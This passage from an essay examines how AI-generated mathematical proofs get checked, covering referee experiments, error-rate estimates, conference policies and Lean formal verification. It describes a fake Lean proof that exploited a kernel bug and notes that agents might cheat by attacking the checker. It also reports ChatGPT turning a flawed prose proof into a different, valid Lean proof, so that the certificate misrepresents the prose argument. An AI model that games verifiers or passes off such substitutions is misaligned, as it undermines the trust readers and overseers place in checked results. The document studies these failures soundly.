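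This is far better than the same company's February results, when it could stand behind only about half of its attempts. It is also better than the second batch of First Proof, in which 22 of 39 solutions failed. But in First Proof, specialists read every solution. In October, a manuscript could avoid withdrawal either because it was correct or because nobody had examined it. (An AI reviewer has also found mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints.)

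A simple estimate shows how much the amount of reading matters:

estimated number of flawed manuscripts = flaws found × manuscripts without a computer check ÷ (manuscripts read closely × chance that a close reader finds a flaw)

The table uses the 422 manuscripts without a Lean version and counts the sign error as the only flaw found. The figures for reading are invented.

| Manuscripts read closely | Chance that a reader finds a flaw | Estimated number flawed |
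|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100% | about 1 |
| 40 | 100% | about 11 |
| 40 | 50% | about 21 |

An estimate based on one error is extremely rough, and the formula assumes that people choose what to read at random. But the public record of one fatal error is consistent with both a nearly perfect collection and one with 20 more fatal errors that nobody has found.

There seems to be no public count of how many manuscripts specialists have read closely, and the individual reports are not encouraging. Brendan Hassett, a mathematician at Brown University, said the write-up he knew best made little sense on a quick read. In a Mastodon post, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who saw one of his favourite problems among those solved. He tried to read the paper and found it so unintelligible that, at a journal, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

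An editor who did that might throw away a correct solution, like some of the badly written ones in First Proof's second batch. Fluent writing can hide an error from readers, but bad writing also makes the colleague less likely to find out whether the problem is solved, because nobody able to find an error may ever read the proof.

According to Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who wants to use one of these results can read work that may be wrong, wait for others to read it, or wait for a formal version. Waiting is sensible for each person, but if all the specialists in a small field wait for each other, an error in a paper with no Lean version can go unnoticed indefinitely.

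The most famous results will not have this problem, because they attract many expert readers. Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that a human who did the same would get "an instant Fields Medal". One such result was OpenAI's claimed proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which in its usual form is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis and follows from it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Levent Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis on 21 November, more than six weeks after OpenAI's release, so the weaker statement is known to be true whether or not OpenAI's argument for it was sound.

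### How long human errors last

Human mathematicians also withdraw papers, and one withdrew a preprint 24 years after first submitting it (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2022). It took about three months to find the gap in Wiles's proof, and only days to find the flaws in Deolalikar's. By comparison, OpenAI's two corrections were at the fast end of the normal range.

In the cases where errors were found quickly, many capable people were checking the proofs. Deolalikar and Wiles claimed to have solved two of the best-known problems in the world. First Proof's February problems had authors who knew the solutions, and the October release was international news. This suggests that how long an error survives depends more on how many specialists want to read the proof than on whether a person or a model wrote it. If so, a release of 722 manuscripts is a problem even when its error rate is low,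 because the number of specialists who could check them has not grown.

Known lifetimes also understate how long errors last, because they exist only for errors that someone has found. The preprint withdrawn after 24 years would have counted as sound in any survey of withdrawals made during its first 23. In the first few days after the October release, specialists had enough time to find errors they would notice on a first careful reading, but on 9 October Aaronson was still writing about "if and when" the relevant mathematicians would understand the papers' new ideas.

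OpenAI's repository has a public log of withdrawals and revisions. A log of careful readings that found nothing wrong would help at least as much, because it would supply the number missing from the estimate above. If specialists chose about 300 of the unformalized manuscripts at random, read them closely and found no fatal errors, readers could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of that size would be free of fatal errors only about 5% of the time. This assumes that the specialists would catch every fatal error, and February's Problem 2 is a reason to doubt that.

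## The cost of checking every line

Specialists who surveyed 300 manuscripts in this way would have to read each one from start to finish. Anyone who wants to rely on a single AI proof would also have to read all of it, if good writing and the author's record no longer show where to look for errors. The worry about AI proofs rests on the assumption that this much reading takes too much effort. For a large release it probably does, but the few measurements of that effort vary widely, and some proofs take little effort to check.

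### What First Proof spent

The second batch of First Proof gives the clearest figures, because the organizers ran all four systems themselves. Abouzaid and colleagues report that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten attempts cost $117 in total. The harnesses cost far more. The last two rows of the table are derived from the first three.

| | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
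| Cost of all attempts | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |
| Solutions graded | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Solutions that passed | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Cost per pass | $531 | $960 | $23 | $1,014 |
| Solutions graded per pass | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The Momus figure is an estimate from list prices, and the ProofCouncil figure leaves out Problem 6, for which ProofCouncil has no log. ProofCouncil's attempt at Problem 4 cost $951, the most of any attempt, and the editors rejected it.

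Reading the solutions took 30 specialists and a two-day meeting. If everyone worked both days, that is 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half per solution, and no solution was longer than 12 pages. ChatGPT's solutions cost an average of $12 each to produce. At an invented rate of $500 a day per specialist, grading each one would cost about $770. "Grading an AI-generated solution is kind of a painful, thankless task," Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, says in Howlett (2026), *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

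Only 17 of the 39 solutions passed, so the referees graded about 2.3 solutions for each usable proof. Two or three people reported on each solution, which makes roughly five to seven reports per usable proof.

Better systems reduce the number of solutions that have to be graded for each usable proof. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems in October's third batch, or about 1.1 solutions per usable proof, compared with 1.5 in June. But the number can't fall below one while somebody has to read each proof before using it.

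Some proofs also need repair. One referee thought an expert would need "anywhere from 2 days to perhaps a week" to fix 10A, ProofCouncil's answer on von Neumann algebras.

Whether checking every line is worthwhile depends on how long the proof would have taken without AI. The contributors of Problem 7 spent two or three hours trying to prove that the answer was yes, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. Grading four AI answers to that problem almost certainly took longer. The contributors of Problem 6, however, put in four to five months of serious effort. ChatGPT and the UCLA harness both solved that problem essentially flawlessly, so checking their proofs would be worthwhile even if it took a week.

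### Two hundred answers to Erdős problems

First Proof's organizers had a human solution to every problem. A Google DeepMind study shows what checking involves when nobody has one. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom started a website in 2023 to track them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running DeepMind's system Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site listed as open in December 2025.

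Aletheia includes a verifier that checks its answers in ordinary prose, and the verifier marked 212 of them as potentially correct. Human graders found 12 of those too ambiguous to classify. The table shows how they classified the other 200.

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but answering the wrong question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

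That is about 15 graded answers for each useful one. Nine of the 13 useful answers matched solutions already in the literature. The other four seemed new, which is one in 50 graded answers, but Feng and colleagues judged that none of them would make a research paper by itself. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems for mathematics, warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include answers found in the literature and some of the 700 problems weren't really open.

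Specialists had to read only 27 of the 200 answers closely, about half of which were useful. Mathematicians who mostly worked in other areas had already ruled out the rest, working quickly and accepting that they would make some mistakes. This first pass could be quick because a reader can reject a proof at the first fatal error but has to reach the end to accept it. Checking many obviously bad proofs therefore takes less time than their number suggests, and most of the time goes to proofs that are correct or nearly so.

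Line-by-line checking can miss the problem with the 50 answers to the wrong question, because every line may be right. Kontorovich reproduces an imaginary dialogue, written by Timothy Gowers around 2000, in which a computer gives an answer with the same flaw. A mathematician asks whether every sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains three of the form *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*, and the computer answers yes, because *d* can be zero. Aletheia's misreadings usually came from definitions, because nobody had given it the website's conventions. For Problem 75, the website had copied Erdős's wording accurately, but Erdős had stated the problem wrongly.

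The longest and hardest part of the study was finding out whether the solutions were already known and whether they addressed the intended problem. The team at one point counted nine new solutions, but the count fell to four as they and outside experts found earlier work. None were dropped because of mathematical errors. Problem 1089, for example, had been settled by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors didn't seem to know that Erdős had asked the question. Checking the proofs line by line took less time and effort, but the proofs were fairly easy, some of them at the level of student exercises.

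Feng and colleagues point out that people who claim AI speeds up science usually count only the successes and leave out the hours spent checking wrong answers, tracking down subtle errors and searching the literature for possible plagiarism.

### Why checking a few steps is not enough

A reader with little time might check some of the steps and hope the rest are similar. Suppose a proof has 400 steps, exactly one is false, and the reader checks 40 at random. The chance of finding the false step is 40/400, or 10%. To have a 90% chance, the reader would need to check 360 steps.

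Extra readers help less if they don't coordinate. If ten people each check 40 random steps of a 400-step proof, the chance that at least one of them checks the false step is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If they divide the proof between them, they cover all 400 steps with the same effort. Whoever reaches the false step still has to recognize it, and a reader who tested line 5 of the horse proof on five horses would have accepted that line.

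Referees used to improve these odds by relying on surface signals. Suppose that an experienced referee can pick out 40 suspicious steps, and that in human proofs the error is among them 80% of the time (an invented figure). The referee then finds the error eight times as often as someone who checks 40 steps at random. If AI writing makes the referee's choice no better than random, that advantage disappears.

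Sampling does work well for estimating how often a system's proofs are wrong. Suppose a model has written 10,000 proofs. Specialists choose 100 at random, read them completely and find that 20 are wrong. The error rate for all 10,000 is then probably between about 13% and 29%. The estimate would be almost as precise for a million proofs, because precision depends mainly on sample size.

A sample of steps would give a similar estimate for a single proof, but the estimate would be useless, since in the example 99.75% of the steps are correct and the theorem is still unproved. Even a small error rate per step can make a long proof very likely to contain a mistake. Kontorovich calculates that if a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, an argument of 1,000 steps has a 0.004% chance of being entirely correct. Current systems do produce long correct proofs,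 so they must do much better than this, presumably by making fewer errors per step and catching some of their own.

Between checking 40 random steps and checking all 400, a reader can test each lemma on small or extreme cases before reading its proof. First Proof's referees found a counterexample to the key lemma of 3B, so the details of the argument built on it no longer mattered. This approach may mean examining ten statements instead of 400 steps. It can expose false lemmas but not faulty proofs of true ones, so it suits a reader who mainly wants to know whether the theorem is true.

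### The reverse centaur argument

Someone who reads every line may still miss the error. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg argue that this is more likely with an AI proof than with a human one. They borrow the term "reverse centaur" from the writer Cory Doctorow. A centaur is a person helped by a machine, such as a chess grandmaster who prepares with a computer. In a reverse centaur, the machine does the thinking and the person watches for mistakes, like the driver of a car on autopilot. The paper is from August 2025, so the refereeing experiments of 2026 can test some of its premises.

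The argument starts from the claim that people are bad at staying alert for rare, unpredictable errors. Tanswell and Berg concede that this claim is too general to test directly, and support it by noting that mistakes regularly get past mathematicians. The comparison with driving is also loose, because a driver has seconds to react, while a referee can reread a page or come back to it the next morning.

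Tanswell and Berg also say that mathematicians have learned to read human proofs, often by stepping back to see whether the overall idea makes sense and the tools suit the problem. First Proof's 1A shows how an AI proof can mislead someone who reads this way. A referee found that its outline of the strategy was "at best misleading", although the technical details were all correct. But Tanswell and Berg acknowledge eye-tracking evidence that mathematicians read line by line anyway. If so, being unable to rely on the overall idea matters less. Readers can also adapt. Although First Proof's referees had only two days together, they noticed that the systems glossed over hard steps and cited sources that didn't support them.

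Evidence is mixed for the premise that AI errors can turn up anywhere, even in routine phrases that no competent mathematician would get wrong. The model that evaluated hard integrals and then dropped factorials from easy sums supports it. But most of the decisive flaws in First Proof lay at the hard step or in a source the proof relied on there. If that pattern is general, a reader who knows which step is hard still has a good place to start. However, First Proof recorded only the flaws that referees found, and they were most likely to miss errors in routine passages.

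Tanswell and Berg add that a language model has no good faith and only imitates phrases such as "one easily checks". But a reader mainly needs to know how often a claim is true when a given model writes that phrase, and specialists could measure that without settling whether models have intentions.

Tanswell and Berg's claim that fluent style makes errors harder to see is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on proofs. A proper test would give referees human and AI proofs with known errors of similar difficulty, then compare how many errors they found and how long they took. Tanswell and Berg also noted that existing tests of models used problems whose answers the researchers knew, which makes checking easier. The Aletheia study is an exception, and its graders had trouble. One solution to Problem 1051 justified an important step by appealing to "standard comparison theorems for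 linear recurrences". Four mathematicians accepted this, a fifth did not, and discussion didn't settle it. The paper used a solution from another run instead.

Checking may well get harder as models improve, because readers who rarely find an error stop paying attention, but this doesn't make the proofs they accept less reliable. Suppose that 50 of a model's 100 proofs are wrong and readers catch 45 of those. They accept 50 correct proofs and five wrong ones, so about 9% of what they accept is wrong. A later model gets only two in 100 wrong, and its bored readers catch just one. They accept 98 correct proofs and one wrong one, an error rate of about 1%. The readers now catch half the errors instead of 90%, but a proof they accept is much less likely to be wrong. Their work also removes fewer errors, since they read 100 proofs to catch one wrong one instead of 45.

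Tanswell and Berg would answer that 99% reliability is still the wrong kind of support. They hold that a proof should give mathematical justification, a higher standard than strong evidence, and they compare a reliable model to a test that shows a number is almost certainly prime. They accept that one mathematician could in principle check and understand an AI proof, but call this possibility "largely a mirage" for a proof of any considerable complexity.

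That seems too strong for proofs of a dozen pages, because First Proof's referees followed several of them to the end. It is more convincing for very long proofs, but then it applies to human proofs too. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, has a human proof of thousands of pages. Tanswell and Berg report that the mathematicians involved believe it contains many errors but trust that experts could fix them all. If that counts as mathematical justification, the difference between human and AI proofs can't be only who wrote them.

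### Who pays for the reading

Kontorovich imagines a system that writes 100 papers a day and gets one wrong. At First Proof's rate of a day and a half per solution, an expert would need about 150 days to check one day's output, and research papers are usually longer than First Proof's solutions. He notes that verifying a paper at the frontier may not be much easier than writing it, and wonders why he wouldn't just work out the mathematics himself.

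But nobody has to read all 100 papers. A mathematician who needs one theorem can read the paper that proves it and the papers that proof depends on, and leave the rest until someone needs them. The total reading time depends on how many results people want to build on. The reading is still worth it for a result that would have taken months to prove.

In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton object to companies imposing this work on mathematicians at all. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians establish theorems through a social process, and they now stress that this process depends on limited human attention. They accuse OpenAI of making arguments that take almost no effort to produce but as much work as ever to read, and of treating mathematicians as unpaid "content moderators".

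DeMillo and Lipton's complaint is strongest on who bears the burden of checking. First Proof's referees volunteered, and the organizers gave them modest research funding. Specialists had agreed to no comparable arrangement for OpenAI's October release. DeMillo and Lipton also say that mathematicians are under no obligation to read the manuscripts, but ignoring them is difficult for anyone already working on one of the 372 problems, who has to find out whether it is still open.

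Some bottlenecks would remain even if checking were effortless and perfect. In the August essay, Tao predicts that verified proofs will pile up faster than people can write readable versions, and that readable papers will then overwhelm volunteer referees. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) argues that if correct proofs become abundant, the scarce resource will be a community's shared understanding of why a result matters and where it could lead.

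### Making authors answerable

The author can often check a proof with less effort than anyone else, and can do it once on behalf of every later reader. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, says in Vels (2026), *AI in math*, that reviewers could once rely on authors to take responsibility for accuracy, so they concentrated on a paper's quality and relevance. If they had to make sure that papers contained no errors, they would need to be far more thorough, and it is unclear whether they would do the extra work.

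Portegies convened the group that wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and more than 4,400 people have signed. It states that when mathematicians publish work done with automated tools, responsibility for correctness and citations "remains exclusively with the human authors". It asks them to make reviewing easier by disclosing the tools, giving precise references and supplying formal proofs where feasible. It also suggests that professional organizations could require a human description of the central arguments, or an outside review before submission. The declaration contains no penalties, so its effect depends on journals and conferences.

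STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further with its rules for 2027. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the area. The conference had about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules.

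The STOC call for papers limits each person to five submissions. All listed authors must be human, take responsibility for the paper under their own names, post it publicly, and disclose any substantive use of AI. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work on camera.

The limit did not keep submissions within the expected range. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, and nobody knows how many would have arrived without the rules. If three members of the 99-person committee reviewed each paper, every member would have about 50 to review, compared with 24 for 800 submissions. Outside reviewers take on some of this work, but there is no sign that their number has doubled.

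A limit per author also doesn't limit the number of authors. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, tried to address this by allowing each person 20 papers, but only one if they had never published at a major conference in the area. STOC's committee reports that submissions to ICLR still tripled, from 20,000 to 60,000. ICLR's rule also means using authors' records for triage again, which is unfair to outsiders, since a modern Ramanujan could submit only one paper.

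The video may do more than the limit, because the work it takes depends on how well the author knows the paper. Someone who has worked on a proof for months can record a talk in a day, while someone who generated five papers in an afternoon has to learn all five first.

### Whether an explanation is evidence

An author's explanation is evidence that a proof is correct only to the extent that the author would have explained it less well if it were wrong. Wiles's lectures convinced the experts, but his proof had a fatal error that emerged only when Katz asked about particular steps.

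How much an explanation helps therefore depends on the kind of error. An author preparing to explain First Proof's 4C would have to say where its main theorem came from, and would open the source to find that the theorem wasn't there. Asking what 8C's "standard arguments" were would probably have exposed its gap too. But someone could give an excellent talk on 5C, covering its strategy and its "key point", without noticing the missing "almost". The sign error in OpenAI's October manuscripts would be just as easy to miss while explaining the proof.

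Explanations should be better at catching answers to the wrong question. An author who has to say why a problem is interesting will struggle if the solution just sets *d* to zero. In the Aletheia study, 50 of the 63 technically correct answers had roughly this kind of flaw, though some of these flaws came from subtle differences in definitions that a talk might not reveal.

A recorded talk also has the weakness that nobody can interrupt it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides and organize the presentation, so a model that wrote a flawed proof could also write a smooth explanation of it. The committee describes the talk as evidence of the authors' understanding, not as a check on the mathematics, and the paper must still contain every proof. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, so STOC could lose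 some correct papers whose authors speak badly.

DeMillo and Lipton propose that when a company believes its AI has solved an important problem, it should submit one result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone to defend it and answer questions from the audience. The society accepts nearly all reasonable abstracts, so giving the talk would not certify the proof, but a company that repeatedly presented flawed proofs would damage its reputation.

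Random sampling is also more useful with live questions. Suppose a questioner picks five of a proof's 400 steps at random and asks the author to justify them. An author who can justify only half the steps will fail on at least one of the five about 97% of the time. Five questions are therefore a good test of whether the author has worked through the proof. But an author who can justify every step except a single false one will still pass almost 99% of the time.

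## What a computer-checked proof does and does not settle

Mathematics, unlike most subjects, has programs that can check all 400 steps, however well or badly they read. Using one is the obvious answer to the complaint that checking takes too much effort. A theorem with a valid Lean certificate is proved. The reader still has to check which theorem was proved and whether the prose published with it gives the same argument.

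### What the kernel checks

Most of Lean helps authors write proofs by looking up earlier results and filling in routine steps. Lean then turns what the author wrote into a fully explicit proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by a fixed rule of logic. Only the kernel has to be right, because it should reject any bad step that another part of Lean produces.

Checking the proofs in Lean would have stopped the most worrying failures in First Proof. Lean accepts a cited theorem only if its proof has already passed the kernel or the author openly declares it as an assumption, so 4C could not have cited its invented theorem as an established result. Lean would also have rejected the step in 5C that used a result about almost every starting shape where the argument needed one about every starting shape. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October over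 a sign error had no Lean version.

The kernel is software, and it has had bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The fake proof exploited a missing check in the kernel, as de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). It also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independently written checker, which had a different bug. Kiran Gopinathan reported the kernel bug on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

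Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down as well. A newer test partly answers his objection. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that the independent checker nanoda caught every one the AI found. A second checker helps unless the same fake proof can also exploit a bug in that checker.

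*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a newer checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote under the supervision of the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. It comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, guards against faults in the software used to build con-leche. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to cheat by attacking the kernel unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

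A fake proof would now have to get past several checkers, including two that have correctness proofs of their own. A bug in all of them is a much smaller worry than a certified theorem whose statement doesn't mean what it seems to.

### Statements that are false and statements that are empty

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about an AI-written certificate. Does the Lean statement match the ordinary mathematical statement? Does the code compile? Does it prove the Lean statement? Does the proof avoid exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel? Computers can do nearly all the work of answering the last three, but the first needs someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

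Buzzard's example is a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but isn't. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any attempted proof.

Some mistakes instead make a statement too easy to prove, and the kernel does not catch those. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The invented Lean theorem below resembles it.

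```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h₁ : Even n) (h₂ : n > 2) (h₃ : n.Prime) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
```

The first line introduces a natural number *n* and three conditions on it. The second line is the claim that there are primes *p* and *q* that add up to *n*, as in Goldbach's conjecture. The proof has three steps.

1. By the first condition, *n* is even, so 2 divides it.
2. By the third condition, *n* is prime, so the only prime that divides it is *n* itself. Therefore *n* = 2.
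3. By the second condition, *n* is greater than 2. This is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction.

The theorem is true, and every checker would rightly accept it, but it applies to no number because none meets all three conditions. The same three steps would prove any other claim about *n*. The conflict between the conditions is easy to see in two lines, but in a research paper one condition might be in the theorem and another in a definition 3,000 lines earlier. A good test is to ask for one example that meets all the conditions, preferably with a Lean proof that it does.

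This difference matters when a statement is too long to read comfortably. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to thousands of pages. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that a reader would have to check, most of them outside Mathlib, Lean's expert-vetted library. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the classification. He thinks the best evidence by far for the statement being right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be incomplete, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. The proof is good evidence against that kind of mistake, but a definition that was too broad could add extra groups to the list and still leave the theorem provable.

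The table lists the main ways in which code that compiles can mislead a reader.

| Problem | What it looks like | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | The word "sorry" makes Lean accept a missing step | List the axioms the theorem depends on |
| Added axiom | The author assumes the hard part | Use the same list |
| Altered definition | A file defines "prime" to mean "odd" | Read every definition that isn't in Mathlib |
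| Impossible conditions | The Goldbach example above | Ask for an example that meets them |
| Weaker theorem | The code proves a corollary of the main result | Compare the statement with the paper |
| Bug in a checker | The Collatz "disproof" | Recheck with several up-to-date checkers |

Adding an axiom to a formal proof can be legitimate. In May 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane, using a theorem from number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence had formalized the proof that this theorem implies the counterexample, taking the theorem itself as an axiom. A month later, according to Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had steered a model to a complete version that assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. The earlier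 version was useful as long as nobody mistook it for a complete proof. On a forum for Lean users, Rute (2025) wrote that each extra axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust", which would make a proof with ten of them about a thousand times harder to trust.

### The code, the paper and the headline

The same result can be stated differently in the code, in the paper's theorem and in the accounts of it that people hear.

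One of OpenAI's October papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary "already an impressive achievement". Of 290 October results with Lean code, he found around 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. That leaves about 250 results whose main theorem might be certified, fewer than the 300 manuscripts in OpenAI's figures, though the two counts may not cover the same files. When Buzzard wrote on 12 November, more than a month after the release, people had not systematically run his four tests on it, although he knew of no reason to expect failures.

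The headline can also be bigger than the paper. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 concerns a fluid driven by a smooth outside force. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, most people who mention "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the version without such a force. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has several versions of the problem, and it said that the problem "has apparently been settled". OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. A reader who only saw that Lean had checked "the Navier–Stokes proof" would not have learned which version it was. (Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a proof for the unforced version on 20 November.)

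### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes prose

A computer-checked proof can establish a paper's main theorem without checking the paper's written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's paper. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they object that the code does not follow the argument in the 166 pages of text, so it does not show that the written proof is correct.

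They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factors *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. This factorization is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof based on the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which is clearly nonnegative for *x* ≥ −1. Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

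The usual procedure makes it likely that a Lean proof will depart from the prose proof it is based on. An AI system uses the prose as a guide and revises the Lean code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks that the code proves the theorem, but not that it follows the prose. If the prose has a fatal error, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues document two mismatches between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof. The first is in Lemma 8.6, which limits how rough an operation's output can be. The paper's lemma requires control of *m* + 4 derivatives of the input to control the first *m* derivatives of the output. The Lean theorem requires *m* + 5, so it proves less. The second is in a bound on the effect of pressure, for which the Lean proof uses a different method and reaches a different formula. Neither formula readily gives the other, although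 the Lean version holds at every moment and the paper claims its own only for almost every moment.

Neither mismatch shows that the prose is wrong, and the researchers explicitly make no claim about whether it is. The paper's sketch of Lemma 8.6 seems correct. It involves an infinite sum with one term for each pair of whole numbers. The four extra derivatives make the terms shrink like the inverse fourth power of the pair's size, and the operation cancels one of those powers, leaving the inverse third. In two dimensions, the sum is finite if the terms shrink faster than the inverse second power, so four derivatives are enough. The Lean proof apparently used a looser estimate.

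The mismatches matter more to people who want to use the paper than to people who want to know whether its theorem is true. Someone who cites Lemma 8.6 in another proof can't rely on the certificate, because no certified theorem matches the lemma. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes the dispute as being about whether the formal statement captures the informal one. This description fits the lemmas better than the main theorem.

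Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder in general than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether a given program will ever stop, which no computer can solve in every case. Deciding what an ambiguous text means can require solving problems of unlimited difficulty. But this result concerns the worst possible texts, so it is weak evidence of how hard it is to translate an ordinary paper. Their own examples are rather encouraging, because GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in just over three minutes once it was pointed to the two suspect passages. The researchers still found it slow and delicate to confirm the mismatches by hand.

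### Two ways to respond to an AI manuscript

In July 2026, Buzzard wanted some background theory in Lean for his project to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He gave Claude Fable and ChatGPT classic papers on finite flat group schemes, a topic in algebraic geometry, and had them write an exposition in ordinary prose. He read it, then passed it to Logos, a company whose tool turns prose into Lean. The next day Logos told him that one claim was false and gave an explicit counterexample.

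The mistake was in the description of a standard construction. "I had missed this myself", he wrote. This is one case, and he doesn't say how carefully he read, but it is what we would expect from the argument about surface signals. He knew the subject and had reason to care about the details, but the error was in a part that experts tend to pass over. The formalization tool had to check it because every later step depended on the claim.

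A few days later, a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written PDF with a claimed counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck. Buzzard replied that he didn't read informal AI mathematics and asked for a Lean version. A 1,076-line file arrived four hours later. In under five minutes, he confirmed that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it matched his colleague's claim, and that the proof compiled. These checks gave him the answer to the question without his having to read the argument.

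Asaf Karagila, a set theorist, had a less happy experience in October, when OpenAI announced a proof that the Partition Principle does not imply the Axiom of Choice. The proof settles a question more than a century old. Under the Axiom of Choice, you can pick one element from each set in any collection of non-empty sets. Under the Partition Principle, a set divided into parts never has more parts than elements. Karagila is well known for his interest in the question and had publicly offered a bottle of whisky for a solution.

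In *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, Karagila (2026) says he looked at the manuscript briefly and decided not to read it. He calls it "unclear, muddled", with slightly wrong terminology, unexpected lemmas and references to unpublished lecture notes, including his own. After more than 15 years in the field, he can usually skim a paper on the Axiom of Choice and see what the author did or meant to do, but he couldn't with this one. He did not look at the Lean code, because he knows little about using Lean and there was an enormous amount of it.

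His main reason was that authors have to make their work accessible to readers. He argues that OpenAI could have asked a few mathematicians for advice before publishing. He also had papers to finish and doctoral students to supervise. He compared the release to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with requests until it can't serve anybody.

Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, reports that some readers thought his refusal to look at the Lean code justified ignoring everything else he said. That seems unfair, because a Lean certificate would not make the manuscript clearer. But his complaints give little reason to doubt the result, since First Proof's referees passed several badly written solutions.

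The two cases differ mainly in how much work it would have taken to check the statement. Buzzard is a Lean expert, and his file was short and used standard definitions. Karagila would have had to learn a new language first. Someone else could check the statement for him and every other set theorist, and they would then know whether the question was settled. They still wouldn't know how it was settled, which is what a specialist usually wants to learn from a proof.

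### Certified, and too long to read

The extreme case is Alpöge's claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has 175,187 files. He said he was releasing only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). Reading that many pages at 20 a day would take about 34 years.

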